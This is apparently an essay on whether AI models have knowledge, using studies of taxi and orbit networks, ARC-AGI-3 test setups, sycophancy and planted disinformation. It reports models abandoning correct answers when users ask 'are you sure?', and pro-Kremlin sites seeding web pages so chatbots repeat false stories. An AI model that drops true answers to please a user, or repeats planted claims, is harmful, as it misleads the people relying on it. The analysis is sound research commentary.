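Changing the task can reveal more about a skill than changing the facts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. A network trained on the shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of new journeys, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

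The researchers then forced the taxi off its route by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. When they replaced 1% of the turns, only 66% of the routes were valid. When they replaced 10%, 6% were valid, and at 50% none were. A second network, trained on routes that wandered at random, still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns.

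Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. The maps included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets, even for the network trained on random routes. They concluded that the networks were very far from having learned the street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' internal activity and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random routes. They could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activity. When they edited this activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the right move for the new position. It had an accurate map and used it, but it lost track of the taxi's position on long, unusual journeys. When they strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position after every move, without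 changing the weights, the success rate on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The detours therefore partly blocked this network's skill. However, the improvement is modest, and the researchers were in effect telling the network where it was. Keeping track of one's position is part of being able to navigate, and the network was not very good at it in these conditions.

The network trained on the shortest routes did not have a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections, and it failed every ride in the detour test. It could succeed again without detours, but so could the tourist with one memorised route. The network was skilled at producing efficient routes but lacked the wider skill of finding its way around Manhattan. Someone who saw only that nearly 100% of its turns were legal could easily have credited it with both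 skills.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello between a network trained on championship games and one trained on artificially generated games. When the researchers forced moves on them, the championship network failed immediately, while the other still played almost perfectly legal games. Good players avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games may teach a network less about the board.

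### Orbits without gravity

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted where a planet would go next almost perfectly. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁m₂/r²,

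where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained the network further on examples of the force and looked for the formula that best described its predictions for new systems. They found a different formula for each of five sets of systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on the distance. A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

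This further training changed the weights. That makes the failure more telling, because examples of the force should have helped a network that already represented the right quantities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what had gone wrong. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in its design indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise in training to keep errors from building up, their network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's path, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces. These changes required a new design and new training, so the original network lacked the skill of working out forces.

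The original network may still have been skilled at predicting orbits. Astronomers could know where Mars would be next month before Newton explained why, and a network could too if it has beliefs. The study counts against the stronger claim that accurate prediction comes with worldly knowledge. The taxi and orbit networks each learned from a single kind of data, so neither result shows how far a general language model's skills extend.

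### One model, two test setups

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the foundation ARC Prize, places a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

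Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the difference between the earlier GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%. The adapted setup kept the model's reasoning between moves, while the standard setup deleted it after every move. In the standard setup, if the model works out on its third move that a switch opens a door, it may have to work this out again on its fourth.

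Letting the model keep its reasoning between moves restores success without retraining. This does not give away the answer, because the model produced the reasoning itself. The standard setup therefore partly blocks a skill the model has. In Sosa's terms, the seat of the competence is the same in both runs. A person who forgot all her thoughts after each move would also play badly, but this would not show that she lacked skill.

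ARC Prize used the standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms. François Chollet, one of its founders, has a different criterion for fairness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out setups that are designed for the test or contain information about its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Two such settings, which kept the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%.

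Chollet's rule fits Sosa's theory well. A general setting is part of the conditions in which people use a model, while a setup designed around the test might contain some of the designers' own skill. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the GPT-6 Astra adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. That makes it harder to compare companies, but it does not mean someone else deserves the credit for the model's performance. Memory also explains only part of the difference between models, since GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on the standard setup than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its reasoning retained.

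### When a user objects

A challenge from a user can also make a model abandon a correct answer, even when the challenge contains no argument. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user asked "are you sure?" The rate depends heavily on the model and the wording. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models in earlier work abandoned between 10% and 80% of their correct answers.

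Some of those answers may have been guesses, which a model would be right to give up. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addresses this by including only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were reordered. When then challenged without being given a reason, Gemma-2-9B changed 0.8% of its answers, Mistral-7B changed 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B changed 38.6%. These are small, older models, but the differences between them show that giving way is not inevitable.

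If a model abandons a right answer when asked "are you sure?" but gives it again in a new conversation, it still has the skill of recalling the fact, and the challenge blocked that skill. But people question answers all the time, so being challenged is an ordinary condition. A model that often gives way to a bare "are you sure?" lacks part of the complete competence, even if it has the fact.

A better response would be to check the answer, and longer replies seem to make that possible. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when models cannot finish reasoning, abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones behave like results of a single tendency to change answers. When models have room to reason, the two behaviors become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Giving models that room therefore restores at least some of the skill without retraining.

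*Not One Belief* (2026) reports less encouraging results for conversational question answering. In its experiments, unsupported challenges led models to abandon correct answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones. This may be because thinking longer can help a model find a mistake in a calculation but cannot supply a date it never learned.

Whether challenges do more harm than good also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it gets a fraction a of its answers right, gives up a fraction c of those and corrects a fraction r of its mistakes, its accuracy changes by

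(1 − a) × r − a × c.

Suppose a model starts with 80% accuracy (a), abandons 10% of its right answers when challenged (c) and corrects 30% of its mistakes (r). Although it is three times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a right answer, its accuracy falls by two percentage points, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* recommends checking for the break-even point, where gains and losses are equal, before calling challenges harmful.

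### Planted falsehoods

A model that searches the web depends on what other people have put there. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow, aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story was invented, but The Decoder reports that six of the ten repeated it as fact. Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence.

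NewsGuard's wider audits give a rougher idea of how common this is. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of responses containing false claims about the news rose from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January 2026 repeated them more than 28% of the time.

NewsGuard chooses claims that are already spreading, and in the 2025 audit some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true or tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary questions. The rates also rose in 2025 partly because most chatbots had declined most questions about news and politics the year before.

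If a chatbot reads a planted article correctly and reports its claims, its reading skill is working, but in misleading surroundings. Researchers could test this by asking the same model the same question with and without the planted pages, which they cannot do in an audit of live chatbots. The experiments with PayPal and football clubs make it likely that most models would answer correctly from a good source.

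That is only a partial excuse, because choosing sources is part of the skill. Four of the ten chatbots did not repeat the story about Grosu, although they had access to much the same web. Gemini has also made mistakes when nobody was trying to deceive it. RNZ reports that in the study by public broadcasters, Gemini took a comedian's column about Elon Musk literally, though a careful reader would have recognized it as satire.

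Planted pages can also affect whether a correct answer counts as knowledge. If a chatbot happens to open the only honest report among dozens of false ones, and would have believed any of the others, it is like Henry, who happens to look at the one real barn among façades. Sosa and Pritchard would disagree about whether it knows.

### Belief without knowledge

After a change in a model's surroundings, the intentional stance, which predicts behavior from ascribed beliefs, works best when the model's information is false but consistent. If we ascribe to a model the belief that Francis is still pope, we can predict its answers about who leads the Catholic Church and who is head of state of Vatican City, even though it no longer knows who the pope is. The same is true of a chatbot that has accepted the story about Grosu and goes on to explain why Moldovans were offended.

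The taxi network trained on the shortest routes does not know the streets, and treating it as if it did fails to predict its turns after detours. Before the detours, an interpreter could predict its turns by supposing that it knew the streets and wanted the quickest way. After a few detours, an interpreter who supposed this would predict legal turns that the network does not make. Ascribing false beliefs about the streets would not help much, because the map implied by the network's directions could not exist. The orbit network's predictions of force fail in a similar way, since no single law describes them.

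A model's answers are harder to classify when someone challenges them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* mentions evidence that models overstate their confidence in a first answer and then overreact when contradicted. An interpreter who took that confidence as a sign of firm belief would wrongly expect the model to keep its answer. Ascribing a desire to agree with the user predicts the change better, but then the final answer reflects the user's opinion rather than the model's knowledge.

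| Change | Is the skill absent, blocked or misled? | Virtue reliabilism | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pope changes after training | Misled | The model may have known who was pope, but its belief about the present is now false | Works: the outdated belief predicts related answers |
| The model has learned of a reform but answers from the old map | Blocked until the question gives a date | A correct answer to a dated question may be knowledge, but an outdated answer is not | Works only if the interpreter allows for how the question is worded |
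| Detours, for the network trained on shortest routes | Absent | It never had the skill of finding its way around the streets | Fails: no consistent beliefs about the streets predict its turns |
| Detours, for the network trained on random routes | Partly blocked | It has a real skill that becomes unreliable on long, unusual journeys | Works until the network loses track of the taxi |
| A network that predicts orbits has to predict forces | Absent for forces | It may know where a planet will be, but not what force acts on it | Works for positions and fails for forces |
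| The test setup deletes the model's reasoning | Partly blocked | The skill is the same in both setups, but one prevents its full use | Works better when the model keeps its reasoning |
| A user asks "are you sure?" | Often blocked, with a weak skill at judging when to hold firm | The first answer may be knowledge, but a wrong answer given to please the user is not | A desire to agree predicts the retreat better than a belief does |
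| Websites plant a false story | Misled, sometimes with a weak skill at choosing sources | The answer is false, so it is not knowledge | Works: belief in the story predicts what the chatbot says next |

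## Surveys of whether people say that models know

People say that ChatGPT knows Finnish or doesn't know what day it is, and researchers write papers about whether models know what they know. Surveys and experiments can show how common such talk is, what prompts it and how literally people mean it. They also help check philosophical arguments that rely on how a case seems, for example on whether Henry seems to know that he is looking at a barn.

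### Philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues, who also ran the platypus test, conducted the most direct survey of experts. In 2024 they questioned 105 people, about half of them philosophers and the rest computer scientists. They recruited respondents through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts at other universities, and told them the survey should take no more than five minutes.

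| Question | Answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | Yes | 11% | 34% |
| | No | 54% | 31% |
| Could they know things in theory? | Yes | 24% | 55% |

In each group, about 35% said neither yes nor no about the models of the time.

Eleven per cent of the philosophers is about six people. Even in a random sample of this size, a figure like 54% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The differences between the two groups are probably too large to be due to chance alone. But the respondents volunteered, and people with strong views about language models may have been more likely to do so.

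The models are also old. In 2024 no language model had yet solved hundreds of open mathematical problems or worked for days on a proof, so some respondents would probably answer differently today. The philosophers' answers might change less, since only 24% said yes even when asked what was possible in theory. Many of the others presumably had an objection that better performance would not remove.

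More recently, researchers have tended to ask experts about other things. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, covers the beliefs of AI researchers and the public about whether AI systems could have experiences. Someone could deny that models have any experiences and still credit them with knowledge, because a functional belief does not require consciousness.

### The popularity of "virtue"

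Before answering these questions, the respondents rated several definitions of knowledge. The one based on virtue was the most popular, and 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. This doesn't necessarily mean that most of them supported virtue reliabilism.

However, the definition follows Zagzebski and so requires a truth-seeking motive, which Sosa's theory does not. A chicken sexer who cared only about his wages could know the chicks' sex on Sosa's theory but not on this definition. The paper makes the confusion more likely because its appendix discusses the definition under the heading of virtue reliabilism and cites Sosa, who describes an intellectual virtue, without mentioning motives, as roughly a quality that helps someone believe more truths than falsehoods.

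Respondents also rated each definition separately, so agreeing with one did not mean rejecting the others. To measure support for Sosa, a survey would have to offer a version with the motive and one without it. It could then ask about someone who is highly skilled but indifferent to the truth.

### A robot called Jarvis

Many studies of the public have used imaginary machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story in which Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The story also stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants rated how much they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater.

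Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. To see whether they meant this literally, Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate four descriptions: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information, and that he was aware. If people were speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for it. They did not prefer those wordings more for the robot than for the employee or the company.

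The result is weaker than it looks, because participants credited Jarvis with knowledge only when the story had just told them that Jarvis knew. They were accepting a description rather than working out what the robot knew from its behaviour. The quotation marks are also a poor test of fictionalism. Readers who are asked whether Sherlock Holmes knew who the murderer was simply say yes, because they take the question to be about the story, and Jarvis was also a character in a story. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that participants may have imagined a futuristic, humanlike machine.

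There was one exception to this pattern. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants ascribed less knowledge to the robot than to the employee. When rain prevented any harm, they ascribed about the same amount to both. The paper's favoured explanation is that after a disaster people look for a human to hold responsible, and so play down the robot's guilt. But the weather after Jarvis spread the fertiliser cannot affect what he knew when he spread it. If the effect is real, how much knowledge people ascribe to machines depends partly on who they think should take the blame.

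### Whether people mean what they say

A person can say that a chatbot knows the bus times and mean only that it is worth asking. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that many studies examine how people ascribe mental states to robots, but few set out to test whether people believe that robots have minds. One possible reason is Dennett's influence on this research. Some readers take him to hold that ascribing a belief is just a way of predicting behaviour, and on that view it may seem unimportant whether people think the robot really has the belief.

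*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) similarly distinguishes genuine belief from mere verbal endorsement. According to the paper, the difference matters in practice because people who believe what they say about chatbots may overestimate them and trust them too much.

People also find it hard to report what they think AI systems are, so researchers often ask about particular capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested messages based on those in the media and found that how the messages present language models changes people's answers. If the same holds for ascriptions of knowledge, a company could get more people to say that its model knows things just by changing its advertisements, even though the model's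 answers would be no more accurate.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend ordinary ascriptions as a reasonable default, but they accept that everyone who thinks models have minds could plausibly be mistaken. Their defence relies on people's reasons for making the ascriptions. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. Nobody would need to meet the pen-pal to infer that he had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny this just because he turned out to be a machine. On this view, one person's long and varied experience with a model could be better evidence than hundreds of ratings of a paragraph about potato fields.

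### Squirrels and lookalikes

Experiments about human knowers are more useful for choosing between theories of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Luck*, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw tested a story similar to the barn case on 135 people in the United States. Darrel, an ecologist, sees an animal with red markings through his binoculars and records that a red speckled ground squirrel is in the area. Participants chose whether Darrel "knows" this or "only believes" it.

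When the animal was a squirrel and nothing nearby could confuse Darrel, 81% of participants said that he knew. In another version, he was looking at a real squirrel, but prairie dogs with the same markings had recently invaded the area, and 67% said that he knew. When he was looking at a prairie dog, only 16% did. The difference between 81% and 67% was not statistically significant, but with about 45 people reading each version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

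Most participants therefore gave the same verdict that Sosa gives about Henry, and disagreed with Goldman and Pritchard. The story differs from the barn case, however, because nearly all the barns in Henry's district are fake, while the story does not say that the prairie dogs outnumbered the squirrels. A story with one squirrel among a hundred prairie dogs might have produced a different result.

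*Knowledge and Luck* reports four experiments in which luck greatly affected people's judgments about knowledge when it changed the explanation of why a belief was true, but had little effect when it could have changed that explanation but didn't. This pattern is close to Sosa's idea of apt belief.

Other experiments have produced less clear results. In a story by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, Katie leaves her pen on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the pen, and another burglar absent-mindedly leaves an identical one in its place. This luck did not seem to make people less willing to say that Katie knew there was a pen on the table, though Nagel and two colleagues later disputed the finding. In *A conspicuous art*, Turri argues that lay people who are questioned effectively agree with philosophers that the characters in Gettier's cases lack knowledge.

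### Confidence

A much larger experiment suggests that ordinary usage is further from any philosophical theory. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues recruited 1,295 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender and political affiliation. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and judged whether he knew a claim about climate change or astrophysics. The descriptions independently varied whether Steve was confident, whether the claim was true, what support he had for it, and whether he was open-minded.

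Steve's confidence had the largest effect on whether people said that he knew the claim. The share who said so was 42 percentage points lower when he was uncertain, and 18 points lower when the claim was false. The strength and source of his support made little difference, and his open-mindedness made no detectable difference. When Steve was confident but the claim was false, people still said that he knew it about half the time. When he was uncertain, they said that he knew it only 31% of the time, even if the claim was true and the scientific support was strong.

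It is surprising that so many people said Steve knew something false when only 16% said this about Darrel. The available answers may partly explain the difference. People judging Darrel could say that he "only believes", while those judging Steve had to answer yes or no to whether he knew, and "no" may have sounded as if he had never heard of the claim. People may also have been describing Steve's point of view, as when someone says "she just knew she would win" about a person who lost. Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues, in *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?*, examined this explanation for an earlier finding, that many people ascribe knowledge to characters whose beliefs are unjustified. Their results went some way towards ruling it out in that case.

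The experiment did not test Sosa's theory, because the descriptions varied only the support Steve received from scientists or members of political parties, and never his own reliability. It gives some reason to doubt that ordinary usage follows a theory like Zagzebski's, which counts open-mindedness as an intellectual virtue.

Nobody in the experiment judged a chatbot. If people treat chatbots as they treated Steve, however, they will give a model more credit for knowledge when it overstates its confidence than when it expresses uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated model could lose credit by telling users that it was only 60% sure.

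### Long odds and unreliable skill

People also distinguish knowing something from having good odds of being right. In *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, Turri reports that when someone learns that 99% of lottery tickets lose, people deny that she knows her own ticket will lose. He attributes this to people processing general information about a population differently from specific information about one item.

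Suppose a model has no information about a certain chemist and answers that she never won a Nobel Prize, only because hardly any chemists do. This method would be right well over 99% of the time. By analogy with the lottery, people would probably still say that the model did not know. A reliabilist would have to explain why this reaction is mistaken or show that the relevant process is less reliable than it seems.

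Turri claims in *Unreliable Knowledge* that, contrary to reliabilism, knowledge does not require a reliable skill. He argues that achievements can come from unreliable abilities. For example, a toddler learning to walk falls most of the time, but when she does cross the room, she does it through her own ability. He also argues that people seem to gain knowledge by inferring the best explanation of their evidence, even where this method is unreliable. Critics reply that these arguments fail and that knowledge does require reliability.

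If Turri is right, a model that writes a correct proof in only 5% of its attempts might still know that one of its proofs is correct. But it would need at least an unreliable ability to recognise correct proofs, and a model that believes every proof it writes has not shown that ability.

### What usage can settle

If a theory of knowledge is meant to describe the ordinary concept, people's judgments are evidence for or against it. The squirrel experiment gives Sosa some support, but such evidence is hard to interpret because people do not always apply the standards they profess. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) describes a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, which tested whether people demand more evidence for knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. They did when asked how much evidence someone would need to gather before knowing, but not when the researchers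 fixed the evidence and asked whether the person knew. A philosopher might likewise say in a survey that models know nothing, then complain to a colleague that ChatGPT doesn't know the new train timetable, as if it were able to know such things.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the concept of knowledge is a good guide to what knowledge is. Nagel has argued that the way people attribute mental states is a reliable guide. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* finds a shortcoming in her argument but still maintains that theories of what knowledge is should draw on how the brain processes attributions of knowledge. Others might say that ordinary usage is only a starting point, which a good theory can correct.

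Experts and the public could all agree that knowledge is true belief due to skill and still be wrong about whether a particular model has the belief or the skill. Similarly, usage determines what the word "sober" means, but someone has to test a driver, rather than poll passers-by, to find out whether the driver is sober.

Survey respondents usually lack the evidence they would need to tell whether a model knows something. In the example of the two footballers born in Manchester, Claude recalled one answer and made up the other, which happened to be correct. People who saw only the answers would have no reason to say that Claude knew one and not the other, however carefully a survey worded its questions.
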